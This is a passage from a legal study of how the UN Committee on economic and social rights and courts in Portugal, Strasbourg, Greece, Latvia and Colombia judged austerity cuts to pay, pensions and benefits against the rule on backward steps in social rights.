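The new wording can be stricter or looser than the old. If a government finds another source of money in the middle of a recession, it should reverse the cut at once, whereas under the letter it might have waited for the recession to end. If the recession ends but heavy debt repayments continue, it may be able to keep the cut for longer. The change also answers part of Warwick's criticism, because an assessor no longer has to decide when the crisis ended. But a government can argue about necessity indefinitely. The Committee did add one check by requiring States that leave a loan programme to review their policies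 and improve the protection of rights in line with the recovery.

Bohoslavsky went back to the older limit, requiring that a backward step be "limited to the duration of the crisis", even though his principles also apply to reforms in less challenging economic times. Taken literally, this would prohibit every backward step outside a crisis, including cutting the largest pensions to fund a new disability benefit. He probably did not intend that, since his list draws on the letter and the 2016 statement, both written in response to financial trouble.

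Governments gave the principles a lukewarm reception. The UN Human Rights Council voted 27 to 14, with six abstentions, to ask the UN human rights office to disseminate them (UN Geneva, 2019). In its resolution, the Council took note of them "with appreciation" and encouraged governments to consider taking them into account, which falls well short of accepting them as law.

Since then, the Committee has kept the idea of a time limit but has not enforced it firmly. When it reviewed Spain again in 2018, six years after telling Spain to keep austerity measures temporary, its members asked about the measures' proportionality and temporary nature and when Spain would lift them (UN Geneva, 2018). The Committee then called on Spain to "consider" ending the measures because they had disproportionately affected marginalized groups and increased inequality, according to CESR's *United Nations urges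 Spain to end detrimental austerity measures* (2018). This was a mild response, since Spain had arguably exceeded the time limit.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Committee applied a similar limit to emergency restrictions. The restrictions had to be strictly proportionate and last only as long as necessary, according to a summary by the human rights organization GI-ESCR. The Committee was still using the 2012 letter in 2025, when it referred a government to it in a recommendation about international lenders' loan conditions, according to Human Rights Tracker.

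War raises the question of derogation again. NORRAG's *Call for inputs* (2026) reproduces the Committee's request for submissions, due by 15 May 2026, on a planned general comment about armed conflict. The International Commission of Jurists' submission (2026) puts the continuous application of the Covenant first among the issues it addresses. The general comment would be a good place for the Committee to say whether an emergency ever changes the test for backward steps, and who decides that the emergency is over.

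For now, a State that cites a crisis to defend a cut must show that the cut is temporary. The Committee said so in *Ben Djazia*, and the 2016 wording is the best guide to how long the cut may last. It is much less clear that the requirement applies to other backward steps. Some reasons for a cut are not temporary, such as a pension fund running out of money because people live longer.

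## The Portuguese Constitutional Court's austerity rulings

Between 2010 and 2014 Portugal's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) reviewed most of the country's main austerity laws and struck down several of the largest cuts. It relied on the principles of equality, proportionality and the protection of legitimate expectations in Portugal's constitution, and did not apply the Covenant's test for backward steps. The protection of legitimate expectations forbids the State to upset, without sufficient reason, plans that people made in reliance on its rules.

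The judges still asked much of what the Committee asks, including whether a cut was temporary, whether it left people enough to live on, and what else the government could have done. But the Covenant test compares what people have now with what they had before, whereas the Portuguese judges mostly compared the losses of public employees with those of everybody else. A government that cut everybody's wages and benefits by a tenth would have been less likely to violate the equality principle, but it would still have to justify the cut under the Covenant.

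### Earlier rulings on social regression

The Court had its own doctrine on retrogression. *O princípio da vedação ao retrocesso social* traces the idea that a State may not undo social gains mainly to Portuguese and German case law. The reasoning is that a State with a duty to realize a right must also not dismantle what it has built for that purpose.

The leading Portuguese case concerned the health service, which Parliament created by law in 1979. After elections, a new government repealed 46 of the law's 65 articles in June 1982, including everything on organization, staff and funding. It put the repeal at the end of a decree about district health authorities and did not mention it in the long preamble.

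In the case that led to the Tribunal Constitucional's *Acórdão n.º 39/84* (1984), the President asked only whether the government could repeal a law that parliament had passed. The Court decided that it could, but also considered whether the State could abolish the national health service at all. Article 64 of the constitution granted a right to health protection and ordered the State to create a national health service, which the Court read as a concrete and permanent obligation. Because Portugal would have breached the constitution by never creating the service, it could not abolish the service once it existed, unless it replaced it with another.

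One argument for the repeal was that the health service had barely started, so patients had lost nothing. The judges called this absurd, because the government was at fault for not carrying out the law. Their answer fits what later writers call normative retrogression, since the repeal removed the legal guarantee even though patients lost no existing services.

In Ruling 509/2002, the Court narrowed the ban on social regression. Parliament had voted to replace the guaranteed minimum income, a benefit for people with very little money, with a new benefit that started at age 25 instead of 18. The Court held that parliament has almost no freedom to reduce existing protection where the constitution contains a precise order to legislate, as it does for the health service. Elsewhere, it held, the ban applies only in extreme cases, because elections would mean little if a new majority could not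 revise the old majority's laws. *As grandes decisões dos Tribunais Constitucionais Europeus* (Miranda and Alexandrino, 2014) reproduces the main passages of the ruling.

The judges struck down the change anyway, finding that it denied young adults the minimum they needed for a dignified existence. They derived this minimum from the constitution's commitment to human dignity, and it serves much the same purpose as the Covenant's minimum core. Parliament rewrote the law and passed it in 2003. Miranda and Alexandrino report that the Court applied the idea less readily afterwards. In 2006 and 2007, for example, it allowed the State to take away a retired official's pension for three years as a disciplinary penalty.

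Neither doctrine did much to protect a public employee earning €1,600 a month when austerity began. The constitution does not require the State to pay any particular salary, and that income was well above the minimum. This probably helps explain why the Court turned to more general principles.

### The loan and the 2011 pay cuts

Portugal's economy shrank by 2.7 per cent in 2009, and in early 2011 the interest rate on its government bonds passed 7 per cent. Parliament rejected a further austerity package and the government resigned. In May 2011 Portugal agreed to a loan of €78 billion from European funds and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF (the "troika") reviewed Portugal's progress every quarter before the lenders paid the next instalment.

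The constitution made it easy to bring these measures before the Court. The President can ask the Court to review a bill before it becomes law. Once it is law, the President, the ombudsman or a tenth of the members of parliament, among others, can request a review. None of them needs a claimant who has lost money. Violante (2021), in *Constitutional Adjudication as a Forum for Contesting Austerity*, notes that between 2012 and 2014 the Court decided each of these cases within five months, except one on the Labour Code. The UN Committee, by contrast, usually reported years after a recession had begun.

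The first pay cuts, in the 2011 budget, came before the loan. They reduced public salaries above €1,500 a month by 3.5 to 10 per cent, with higher rates for higher salaries. Opposition members of parliament challenged the cuts, and the Court upheld them in Ruling 396/2011. According to *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny* (Canotilho, Violante and Lanceiro, 2015), the Court reasoned that the constitution protects the right to be paid for work but does not guarantee a fixed amount. The judges also regarded the cuts as temporary, even though they expected them to last several years, because the cuts were a response to an exceptional situation.

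The Court also had to explain why public employees should pay for something that benefits the whole country. It reasoned that they are paid from public funds and have a special duty to serve the public interest, so they are not in the same position as other workers. Cutting their pay also saved money quickly. The Court accepted the difference in treatment within certain "limits of sacrifice", but did not say what those limits were.

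### Two months' pay in 2012

Portuguese employees normally receive fourteen monthly payments a year. The two extra payments are holiday pay in the summer and Christmas pay in November. Pedro Passos Coelho, who became prime minister in June 2011, had promised during the campaign that there would be no further austerity. His government's 2012 budget kept the 2011 cuts and also suspended both extra payments for public employees and pensioners receiving more than €1,100 a month. Those receiving between €600 and €1,100 lost part of them. The suspension was to last as long as the loan programme, until at least 2014.

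The government argued that public employees earned more on average than private ones and had more secure jobs. In Ruling 353/2012 the judges replied that nobody had shown this, and that it would not justify the difference even if it were true. The only good reason left was that the measure saved money quickly and with certainty. The judges accepted that this justified treating public employees somewhat worse than others, but not this much worse. People with high incomes from other sources were making no comparable sacrifice, and the government could have looked elsewhere for savings or revenue.

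A salary of €1,600 illustrates what had changed between the two rulings. It fell in the lowest band of the 2011 cuts, which reduced each payment by 3.5 per cent, to €1,544.

| Budget | What the employee receives | Total for the year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 14 payments of €1,600 | €22,400 | None |
| 2011 | 14 payments of €1,544 | €21,616 | 3.5% |
| 2012 | 12 payments of €1,544 | €18,528 | 17.3% |
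| 2013, as passed | 13 payments of €1,544 | €20,072 | 10.4% |
| 2013, after the ruling | 14 payments of €1,544 | €21,616 | 3.5% |

The 2012 measure took away two payments, and the judges assessed it together with the cut already in force. Assessing the cumulative sacrifice stops a government from defending each reduction separately as modest. The choice of baseline under the Covenant raises the same problem.

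In July 2012, the Court found the suspension unconstitutional but let it stand for the rest of the year. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports that the judges required the payments to resume in 2013. The employee on €1,600 therefore never received €3,088 that the State had withheld in breach of the constitution.

There is a practical case for suspending the remedy, since half the budget year had passed and the next loan instalment depended on the deficit. But a government that expects this treatment has less reason to obey the constitution, because it can keep the first year's savings even if it loses in court. Violante interprets the 2012 ruling as a warning that the Court would enforce the limits next time. This is plausible, and the next ruling supports it, but the warning left the losses with the people whose rights the State had infringed.

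### The 2013 budget

The government responded by restoring Christmas pay and cutting only holiday pay. It also introduced one of the largest tax rises in Portugal's history. It reduced income tax brackets from eight to five, generally raised rates, and added a 3.5 per cent surtax on income above the minimum wage.

President Aníbal Cavaco Silva, who came from the main governing party, challenged three articles of the budget on 2 January 2013. The ombudsman and two groups of opposition members of parliament brought challenges too. A law firm's note, RFF & Associados' *The Constitucional Decision On The 2013 State Budget* (2013), describes the President's request, and the challengers contested nine main measures in all. The Court decided on 5 April. It struck down four of them:

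- the suspension of holiday pay for public employees;
- the same suspension for people on public teaching and research contracts;
- the suspension of 90 per cent of pensioners' holiday pay;
- new levies on sickness and unemployment benefit.

The Court upheld the other five measures: the monthly pay cuts dating from 2011, lower overtime pay, a special contribution from larger pensions, the new tax brackets and the surtax.

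How much holiday pay public employees lost depended on their salary. Those earning more than €1,100 a month lost the whole payment. Those earning between €600 and €1,100 received €1,320 minus 1.2 times their monthly salary. An employee on €600 therefore lost nothing, while one on €800 received €360 instead of €800, a loss of 3.9 per cent of annual pay.

In *Acórdão n.º 187/2013* (2013), the Tribunal Constitucional first considered whether the cut to holiday pay breached the principle of legitimate expectations. A change in the law breaches this principle if people could not reasonably have foreseen it and no overriding constitutional interest made it necessary. The court accepted that its own 2012 ruling might have led employees to expect their holiday pay, but it found no breach because the cut was part of a plan lasting several years and the State clearly needed to be able to borrow.

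The Court held that the suspension violated the equality principle, which it applied in two stages. It asked whether there was a reason to treat public employees differently, and then whether the extent of the difference was proportionate to that reason. The government easily met the first requirement, because a cut in public pay reduces State spending immediately and by a known amount, and the State cannot cut private salaries in the same way.

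At the second stage, the government argued that it had limited the difference by giving back one payment and taxing everybody. For the employee on €1,600, the loss had fallen from 17.3 to 10.4 per cent. The judges replied that a tax on everybody could not make up for a pay cut that private employees did not suffer, and that public employees had to pay the higher taxes out of reduced salaries. According to the ruling, the pay cuts and taxes together left public employees with even less disposable income than the 2012 measures had.

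This part of the reasoning is open to criticism, because if a general tax rise does not reduce the difference between the two groups, it is hard to see why it should greatly increase that difference. A partial answer is that the same tax hurts more when somebody has already lost a month's pay. But the judges did not explain how much difference they would have accepted. The ruling shows that 3.5 per cent was acceptable for this employee and 10.4 per cent was not, so a finance minister would have to guess whether a figure in between would be acceptable.

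Employees earning between €600 and €1,500 a month lost holiday pay but had no cut to their monthly pay. The judges considered these salaries so low that losing even part of the holiday pay was too heavy a burden, especially when much higher incomes from other sources were untouched. They did not find that the cut took people below the minimum for a dignified existence, which they measured by the national minimum wage. That wage was €485 a month, and the cut applied only to salaries from €600.

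### The burden that grows with time

The most important step in the 2013 ruling was the Court's rejection of the government's claim that it had no alternative to cutting pay. In 2011 the Court had accepted that only pay cuts could reduce the deficit quickly enough. By 2013 the government was on its third budget in a row with the same aim, and it still described the cut as the only option. The judges pointed out that the loan agreement of May 2011 already included various ways to limit the running costs of central and local government, and the government had had time to use them.

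The judges then adopted a formula from a separate opinion in the 2012 ruling. Under this formula, the legislature must do more to find alternatives as time passes, so that the difference in treatment does not become excessive for the people who bear it. It must also support its choice with projected figures for the various ways of raising revenue or cutting spending. To renew the cut, a finance ministry would therefore have needed something like a costed list of alternatives, with reasons for rejecting each one.

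General Comment No. 19 contains a similar requirement, but the Committee presumes against the State from the start. The Portuguese Court began with a presumption in the legislature's favour, because it strikes down unequal treatment only where somebody shows that it lacks a reasonable justification. The judges gave the government the benefit of the doubt in the 2011 emergency but gradually withdrew it, and by the third year their approach looked much more like the Committee's.

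A burden that grows over time also means that no one has to decide when a crisis has ended, a question the Committee's 2012 letter on austerity left open. A government may keep a cut while the economy is weak, but it needs better evidence each year. However, the judges did not specify how fast the burden grows, so a government drafting its second budget could not be sure what it would have to prove for its third.

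The approach also deals with cuts that a government renews every year. The judges reasoned that the monthly pay cuts must be temporary because parliament had to pass them again in each budget, which a permanent cut would not have required. That reasoning alone would let a government keep a cut forever by renewing it every year. The growing burden prevents this by making each renewal harder to defend than the last.

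Time had the opposite effect under the principle of legitimate expectations, because people whose pay has been cut for three years have little basis for expecting full pay in the fourth. If the judges had relied on that principle alone, the government's case would have become stronger the longer austerity lasted.

The 2013 ruling only partly resembles the Covenant test. The judges did not ask whether the State was using the maximum of its available resources or whether employees had taken part in the decision. They also did not identify an alternative that would have raised the same money with less harm. They decided that the government had not done enough to justify its choice, which is how the UN Committee treated the sale of public housing in *Ben Djazia*.

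### Benefits for people who were ill or out of work

The 2013 budget cut sickness benefit by 5 per cent and unemployment benefit by 6 per cent through deductions labelled as social security contributions. Each rate applied to everyone receiving the benefit, including people already on the lowest amount the law allowed. An unemployment benefit of €500 would have fallen to €470.

The judges were fairly lenient on most of the arguments. According to Canotilho and colleagues, they held that the right to social security does not fix the amount of a benefit and that what the State can provide depends partly on its finances. They would have found a breach of that right only if the deductions had been so large that the payment no longer counted as a benefit from a contributory scheme.

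The judges struck down the law because it had no clause to protect people on the lowest benefits. They considered it unreasonable to place its burden on the most vulnerable recipients, and held that the State must preserve an "essential core of minimum guarantees" even in an economic emergency. This is the closest the Portuguese rulings come to the Covenant's minimum core.

The government passed the levies again for 2014, this time with a guaranteed minimum, and the Court struck them down again. The judges thought it unreasonable to impose a further sacrifice on people whose incomes had already fallen because of illness or unemployment. The government might have felt misled, since it had apparently fixed the defect that the judges identified in 2013.

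### The pension contribution that survived

The 2013 budget took 90 per cent of holiday pay from pensioners whose pensions were above €1,100, a loss the President calculated as 6.43 per cent of annual income. The judges struck this down for much the same reasons as the cut for employees. They also gave more weight to pensioners' legitimate expectations, because workers can look for a better job or retrain, while retired people have already made the main decisions of their working lives and rely on the State to pay the pensions it promised.

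Yet the judges upheld the special solidarity contribution, a deduction from larger pensions, although it could cost pensioners far more. Many commentators had expected the Court to reject it. The contribution began at 3.5 per cent on monthly pensions of €1,350 and reached 10 per cent at €3,750, with further rates of 15 and 40 per cent on the highest amounts. A pensioner with €2,500 a month paid €175, or 7 per cent.

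The judges gave three main reasons. The contribution was temporary. The money went to the bodies that pay pensions, which helped the system keep meeting its obligations. And parliament was free to finance the system in new ways, although collecting social security contributions from pensioners was unusual. In 2014 the Court upheld a wider version that applied to pensions from €1,000 a month, giving weight to the higher rates on larger pensions.

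So a pensioner with €4,000 a month got back the holiday pay, worth 6.43 per cent of annual income, but still had to pay a contribution of 10 per cent. This would make no sense if only the size of the loss mattered. It is easier to defend when the two measures are compared across all pensioners, because the holiday pay rule affected even people with pensions a little above €600, whereas the contribution exempted everybody below €1,350.

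### Dismissals, working hours and public pensions

The lenders and the government renegotiated the loan terms after the April ruling and made up the lost savings with other measures, several of which also came before the Court.

One bill would have allowed the State to dismiss public employees if it could not find them another post within 12 months of a reorganization or budget cut. In Ruling 474/2013 the Court found the grounds for dismissal too vague and held that the bill breached legitimate expectations. Long-serving employees had a legal guarantee that they would lose their jobs only through their own fault. The government had also strengthened their expectations by citing job security to justify cutting their pay, so it could not reasonably weaken that security afterwards.

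By contrast, in Ruling 794/2013 the Court upheld a law that lengthened the working week of public employees from 35 to 40 hours without raising their salaries, which lowered pay per hour by 12.5 per cent. The judges acknowledged that this was in effect a pay cut and a considerable sacrifice, but accepted it because it brought public employment closer to private employment and allowed offices to stay open longer. The longer week was a clear step backwards from what public employees had before, and it had no end date, so the result shows how much the Court's decisions depended on equality between public and private employees.

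In December 2013, in Ruling 862/2013, the Court unanimously rejected a permanent cut of up to 10 per cent in the pensions of former public employees. European Sources Online's *Major austerity drive in Portugal deemed illegal* (2013) reports that commentators counted this as the fourth time the Court had blocked a key austerity measure. The government argued that the separate pension scheme for public employees was unsustainable and unfair to younger people. The judges replied that the scheme's contributions no longer covered its costs because the State had closed it to new members, and that society as a whole should meet the shortfall. They said that cutting pensions already in payment might be justified as part of a well-studied general reform, but they regarded this cut as a way to save money immediately.

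This standard is demanding and would also suit the Covenant test. A government that cites the interests of future generations to justify a measure has to show that the measure addresses the long-term problem, for instance with projections for the whole pension system.

### The end of the emergency

The 2014 budget replaced the 2011 pay cuts with larger ones, which ranged from 2.5 to 12 per cent and began at salaries of €675 instead of €1,500. The Court struck them down on 30 May 2014 in Ruling 413/2014, finding the sacrifice much greater than the one it had accepted in 2011. It again limited the effect of its decision, though less than in 2012. The cuts ended on the day of the ruling, and the government kept what it had saved in the previous five months. Violante calls the 2012 remedy the only one of its type, which is correct if "type" means remedies that let an unconstitutional cut continue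 after the judgment.

The government then proposed to bring back the 2011 rates, reduce them by a fifth in 2015 and phase them out by 2018. The President asked the Court to examine the bill before it became law, and in Ruling 574/2014 the Court allowed the cuts for 2014 and 2015 but not for 2016 to 2018. The employee on €1,600 would lose 3.5 per cent for the rest of 2014 and 2.8 per cent in 2015, then return to full pay.

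For the first two years, the judges relied on the facts that Portugal was still subject to the EU's procedure for countries with excessive deficits, that its finances had not returned to normal, and that the cuts would shrink. For the years after 2015, they could no longer see the cuts as a temporary response to an emergency, particularly because the bill did not fix how quickly the cuts would shrink. They added that the State could not base its whole plan for balanced budgets on continual sacrifices by its employees.

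The government tried to replace the solidarity contribution on pensions with a smaller, permanent one. Somebody with a pension of €1,500 would have paid €30 a month instead of €52.50. The Court struck down the new contribution in Ruling 575/2014, although it had upheld the larger one earlier that year. The new version left out private pension schemes, so the judges considered it a simple pension cut. It also lowered the rate more for some large pensions than for small ones, which was hard to reconcile with the government's claim to be securing the system's future.

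### What the rulings cost and changed

Violante puts the cost of the April 2013 ruling at €1.35 billion. That was roughly 0.8 per cent of national income, based on the government's budget report, which valued a saving of €330 million at 0.2 per cent. The agreed deficit limit that year was 5.5 per cent. This was a serious amount to find with a quarter of the year gone, but small beside the €78 billion loan.

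The government had to look for other savings or seek new terms from its lenders, as JURIST reported in *Portugal court finds provisions of 2013 budget unconstitutional* (2013). The European Commission was displeased, and officials in Brussels responded that the programme's success depended on Portugal's main political institutions uniting behind it (von Homeyer and Kommer, *Verfassungsgericht kippt Sparhaushalt*, 2013). The ruling set off a political crisis in which the finance minister resigned.

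The lenders also changed the loan agreement to reduce the risk of further defeats. It now required the government to consider fairness between public and private employees and between generations when designing reforms. It also favoured general laws that the Court could examine before they took effect. The rulings therefore influenced policy before anybody went to court, which the UN Committee has rarely managed to do. When the May 2014 ruling left another gap in the budget, the government failed to agree replacement measures with the troika and gave up the last instalment of the loan to avoid prolonging the programme.

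Violante links the rulings to the change of government in 2015, when left-wing parties that had long refused to work together agreed to support a new government. They presented their alliance as a defence of the constitution. The rulings gave them a shared way to make that case, but years of falling incomes and high unemployment would have hurt the parties then in power even without the rulings.

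### The dispute over courts and budgets

*O control xudicial das políticas de austeridade* (Aymerich Cano, 2013) describes how people pressed the Court to decide the 2013 case quickly and, depending on their politics, to either annul the budget or leave it alone.

Critics accused the Court of taking over decisions that belong to elected politicians. A budget involves thousands of choices that affect each other, and judges see only the challenged measures. If they strike one down, the government must find the money elsewhere, and the replacement may be worse. The events of 2013 give this objection some force. The government raised everybody's taxes after the 2012 ruling, and by the Court's own account, public employees ended up with less disposable income than under the measures it had struck down.

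The judges had tried to limit their role, saying repeatedly that they were not choosing the best economic policy and leaving parliament to decide how to reduce the deficit. The requirement to produce figures for the alternatives fits this aim, because it specifies what the government must explain but leaves the choice to the government. Canotilho and colleagues also emphasize how much austerity the Court allowed, including the 2011 pay cuts, the tax rises and the longer working week. All three were law clerks at the Court when they wrote this, but the outcomes they list are on the public record.

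Several legal scholars made a second criticism, calling the Court "insular" or "parochial" because it treated the cuts as Portugal's own choices when the lenders had demanded many of them. Violante confirms that the suspension of holiday and Christmas pay in 2012 implemented a condition of the loan, and that the judges did not mention this. A European Court of Human Rights decision on the 2012 pension cuts quotes another loan condition, which required Portugal to save at least €445 million on pensions above €1,500.

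In 2014 the judges replied that EU law set the deficit target and left each country to choose how to reach it. That was a good answer for the period after the loan programme, when Portugal was receiving recommendations, but it works less well for 2012 and 2013, because a government that must satisfy its lenders every three months is not really free to choose. Still, the lenders agreed to other measures after the April 2013 ruling, so the government had more room to negotiate than it had suggested when it called the holiday pay cut the only option.

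Violante also defends the Court on democratic grounds. A government that had resigned negotiated the loan and sidelined parliament, and the State never published the agreement in its official journal or issued an official translation. When politicians present every measure as unavoidable, she argues, a court may be the only place where anybody has to discuss the alternatives. The opposition brought some of the challenges, but Cavaco Silva brought nine over three years against laws his own side had passed, and the Court found something unconstitutional in every one.

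The judges disagreed more over time and wrote more separate opinions. Canotilho and colleagues suggest that broad principles such as equality helped a majority to form, since judges who differed about social rights could still agree that one group was bearing too much. But a majority that agreed only on this could do little for people who lost no more than everyone else. The 2013 tax changes reduced relief for health, education and housing costs, and the Court upheld them partly because the government was asking all taxpayers to contribute more.

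## How other courts and monitoring bodies judged austerity cuts

Portugal's Constitutional Court found the 2012 cut to pensioners' holiday and Christmas payments unconstitutional, but let the State keep that year's savings. Within ten weeks, two affected pensioners complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. That court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty mostly about civil and political rights. Its decision in *Da Conceição Mateus and Santos Januário v. Portugal* (2013) allows a comparison of how two courts judged the same cut.

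### The Portuguese pensions in Strasbourg

António da Conceição Mateus had a pension of €722.87 a month and Lino Santos Januário had one of €910.92. The European Court of Human Rights put their losses for 2012 at €1,102.40 and €1,368.04, or 10.8 and 10.7 per cent of their annual pensions. The figure for Da Conceição Mateus looks wrong, because under the formula in the budget law he should have lost about €541, or 5.3 per cent. The judges may have counted his loss twice. This probably didn't affect the outcome, since Santos Januário did lose 10.7 per cent and his complaint also failed.

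The pensioners had not relied on any particular article of the Convention, which contains no general right to social security. The judges treated the case as a property case under Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol. They interpret that article to mean that a State need not offer pensions, or pensions of any particular size, but that once its law promises somebody a pension, the entitlement counts as a possession and the State must justify reducing it.

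To do so, the State must have acted lawfully and in the public interest, and struck a fair balance between that interest and the individual's rights. The Strasbourg judges accepted that the cut had a legal basis despite the Portuguese ruling. Portugal's constitution allows its Constitutional Court to limit the effects of such a ruling for exceptional reasons of public interest, and the court had done so in the order that left the two men without their money.

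The European Court of Human Rights generally respects a legislature's judgment of the public interest unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It gives States even more latitude in deciding how to divide scarce money. It found the Portuguese cuts clearly in the public interest, and took the size of the loan programme as evidence that the crisis was exceptional.

The remaining issue was whether the two men had borne an excessive burden. In principle, taking away someone's entire means of subsistence would violate the right to property, but a reasonable reduction would not. Portugal had kept paying the basic monthly pension in full, the losses were below 11 per cent, and the cuts were due to last three years. The judges said it was not for them to decide whether Portugal could have reduced the deficit in better ways. All seven found the complaints "manifestly ill-founded" and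 therefore inadmissible, so the case never reached a full judgment.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from some of the same facts. The Portuguese judges considered the burden heavier because the cuts had lasted three years, on top of inflation and frozen pensions. The Strasbourg court counted the three years in the State's favour because the cuts had an end date. It did not treat an end date as essential, since in May 2013 it had accepted Greek austerity measures that it described as not transitory.

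But the two decisions do not flatly contradict each other, because their results differed partly through Strasbourg's deference and partly because it was answering a different question. The Portuguese judges compared people paid from public funds with everybody else and found the difference in treatment too large. The Strasbourg judges looked mainly at how much each pensioner had lost. They dealt with the comparison in one sentence, holding that cutting public pay and pensions without equivalent cuts in the private sector was not disproportionate. A loss of 10.7 per cent may be bearable and still be unfair if people with larger incomes lose nothing.

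### Greek pensions and the missing study

The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, also has a treaty on social rights, the European Social Charter of 1961. A body of experts, the European Committee of Social Rights, monitors compliance with it. Trade unions and some other organizations can bring collective complaints against States that accept the procedure, and do not need to name an individual victim.

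In January 2012, a Greek pensioners' federation complained to the European Committee of Social Rights about cuts to main and supplementary pensions and to pensioners' Christmas, Easter and holiday bonuses. In *Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA-ETAM) v. Greece* (2012), it challenged six laws from May 2010 to October 2011, according to the Council of Europe's *Processed complaints*. In December 2012, the Committee found a violation of Article 12(3) of the European Social Charter, under which States undertake to "endeavour to raise progressively" their system of social security.

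That promise resembles progressive realization under the Covenant, but the European Committee did not presume that a reduction was unlawful. The Council of Europe (2014) gave the Committee's reasons in a resolution drafted for its member governments. A State in economic trouble may reduce benefits if it keeps the system at a satisfactory level and takes account of what beneficiaries could legitimately expect. It must show that the restrictions are necessary for a purpose such as protecting the public interest, and that it has tried to give the most vulnerable people sufficient protection.

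The European Committee would have accepted some of the cuts on their own, including the restrictions on holiday bonuses, cuts to sufficiently high pensions, and limits on pensions for people young enough to keep working. It found a violation because of the cumulative effect of the cuts, a factor Portugal's judges had also considered in their 2012 ruling.

Greece did not contest the federation's information on the combined effect of the cuts, so the outcome depended on what Greece could show in its defence. It had not done even "the minimum level of research and analysis" needed to assess the impact on vulnerable groups. It had not discussed the available studies with the organizations concerned, and nobody had investigated whether other measures would have limited the damage.

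Greece had a reasonable excuse for not doing research in May 2010, when it had to act urgently. The excuse is much weaker for the law of October 2011, because by then the government had been able to study the effects of its earlier cuts for almost 18 months. The European Committee acknowledged the urgency but still required some research. It ruled against Greece because the government had not looked for a better measure, although the Committee did not identify one itself.

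The follow-up was mild. In July 2014 the Council of Europe's member governments took note of Greece's reply and said they looked forward to hearing that the situation complied with the Charter. Greece had told them that, from January 2013, it was protecting pensions below €1,000 a month and reducing larger ones by 5 to 20 per cent. It also listed a €360 pension for some uninsured elderly people and a pilot minimum income scheme in two regions. The reply did not include the missing study or a promise to restore what pensioners had lost.

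In a later case about Greek austerity, the European Committee found several violations but held that Greece had not breached its duty to pursue a high level of employment, even though unemployment had risen sharply (Northeastern University School of Law, *Greece's Violations of Social Charter Not Justified by Economic Crisis*, 2017).

According to the Greek Reporter, Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that the pension cuts of 2010 and 2011 were legal but that the private-sector pension cuts of 2012 breached both the Greek constitution and the European Convention. The European Committee, by contrast, had found fault with the earlier cuts. The Greek court ordered the State to restore pensions only from the date of the ruling, so pensioners did not get back what they had already lost.

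### Latvia's pension cuts of 2009

In the second quarter of 2009, Latvia's economy was shrinking faster than any other in the European Union. The country relied on international loans, and the lenders required it to cut 500 million lats, its currency at the time, from the budget. On 16 June, parliament passed a law that reduced old-age pensions from 1 July 2009 to the end of 2012, by 10 per cent for pensioners without jobs and 70 per cent for those with jobs.

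In its *Judgment in the case No. 2009-43-01* (2009), the Constitutional Court of Latvia accepted that the State has wide freedom in social policy and that the constitution does not guarantee a pension of a specific amount. But it required parliament to "present and justify" a legitimate aim. The judges held that reducing the deficit could not by itself justify taking away rights people already had, but accepted the aim of keeping the pension system solvent, citing the UN Committee's General Comment No. 19.

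The cuts then had to be proportionate. For the Latvian judges, this meant that the cuts had to help achieve the aim, that no less restrictive measure could achieve it, and that the benefit to society had to exceed the harm to individuals. The law met the first requirement, although the cut for working pensioners had saved about 6.2 million lats less than planned in its first three months.

It failed the second requirement. People had suggested alternatives including a maximum pension of 350 lats, a cut of 50 per cent for working pensioners, higher social insurance contributions and lower spending by ministries. The judges found that these proposals "were just uttered, not reviewed". The welfare ministry admitted that it had no time to consider alternatives, and the cabinet thought that discussing them would not have been rational because the deficit was so urgent. According to the note accompanying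 the bill, nobody had consulted experts and the cuts might be unconstitutional.

The government also relied on its 11 June agreement with unions, employers and a pensioners' federation. The judges considered these groups' participation merely formal, and the federation told the court that the decision had already been made. At a meeting two days before the agreement, the federation and the welfare minister had agreed on a 20 per cent cut for working pensioners with more than 100 lats a month, but the cabinet had not approved it.

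The law showed signs of haste. It cut the pensions of disabled people who had moved onto an old-age pension, but not those of people who had reached retirement age and kept a disability pension. Parliament had to correct this in September. A pensioner with a small part-time wage could lose more in pension than the job paid, while those who lived on royalties or income from their own farms escaped the 70 per cent cut. Because the 10 per cent cut applied to every pension, however small, it could force people to apply for social assistance.

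Latvia had promised its lenders these specific cuts, but the judges found no evidence that the lenders had demanded them. The lenders had set the total savings and let Latvia choose how to make them. The judges also held that the cabinet could not accept such important loan terms without parliament, so its promises could not by themselves justify restricting a constitutional right.

The judges examined the State's finances just as thoroughly. Parliament told them that the social insurance reserve had fallen from 951.1 million lats in January to 153.5 million in August, but the figure in the case file for 1 September was 845.4 million. The judges also blamed much of the shortfall on an earlier political decision to pay a parental benefit out of social insurance from 2008 without raising contributions. That benefit would cost about 83 million lats in 2009, nearly as much as the roughly 88 million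 the pension cuts were meant to save.

The law also breached the principle of legitimate expectations. It took effect two weeks after parliament passed it, but employees had to give a month's notice, so a working pensioner who would have been better off resigning could not do so in time to avoid the 70 per cent cut. The judges held that parliament could reduce pensions temporarily only if it also provided for repaying the money later, and that it should have exempted some groups or cut their pensions at a different rate.

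The repayment rule goes further than the Covenant test. It turns a temporary cut into a compulsory loan from pensioners, which helps a State that is short of cash for a few years but not one whose pension system costs too much in the long run. The rule could also lead a government that wants to keep the savings to prefer permanent cuts, since the judges noted that they had previously allowed limits on working pensioners' pensions, and contrasted the 2009 law with a comprehensive change of policy. The UN Committee encouraged the opposite in its 2012 letter.

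The Latvian judges declared the cuts invalid from the day parliament passed them, for all affected pensioners and not only those who had complained. Because immediate repayment could have destabilized the budget, they gave the State until 1 March 2010 to stop the deductions and until 1 July 2015 to repay everything. Unlike the pensioners in Portugal, those in Latvia were entitled to full repayment.

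The US Embassy in Riga (2009) reported that the ruling affected about $400 million of reductions in 2009 and 2010. It accurately explained that the judges regarded pension cuts as permissible in principle but found that the government had not shown enough deliberation. According to ESCR-Net, the International Monetary Fund later pressed Latvia harder to reduce retirement before the age of 65.

### Colombia's presumption

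Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only one of these four bodies that formally presumes against backward steps. It reviews laws partly against the Covenant. In *Sentencia C-271/21* (2021), it held that once the presumption applies, a measure is unconstitutional unless the authorities present reasons that could justify the backward step. The State must also respect the basic content of the right.

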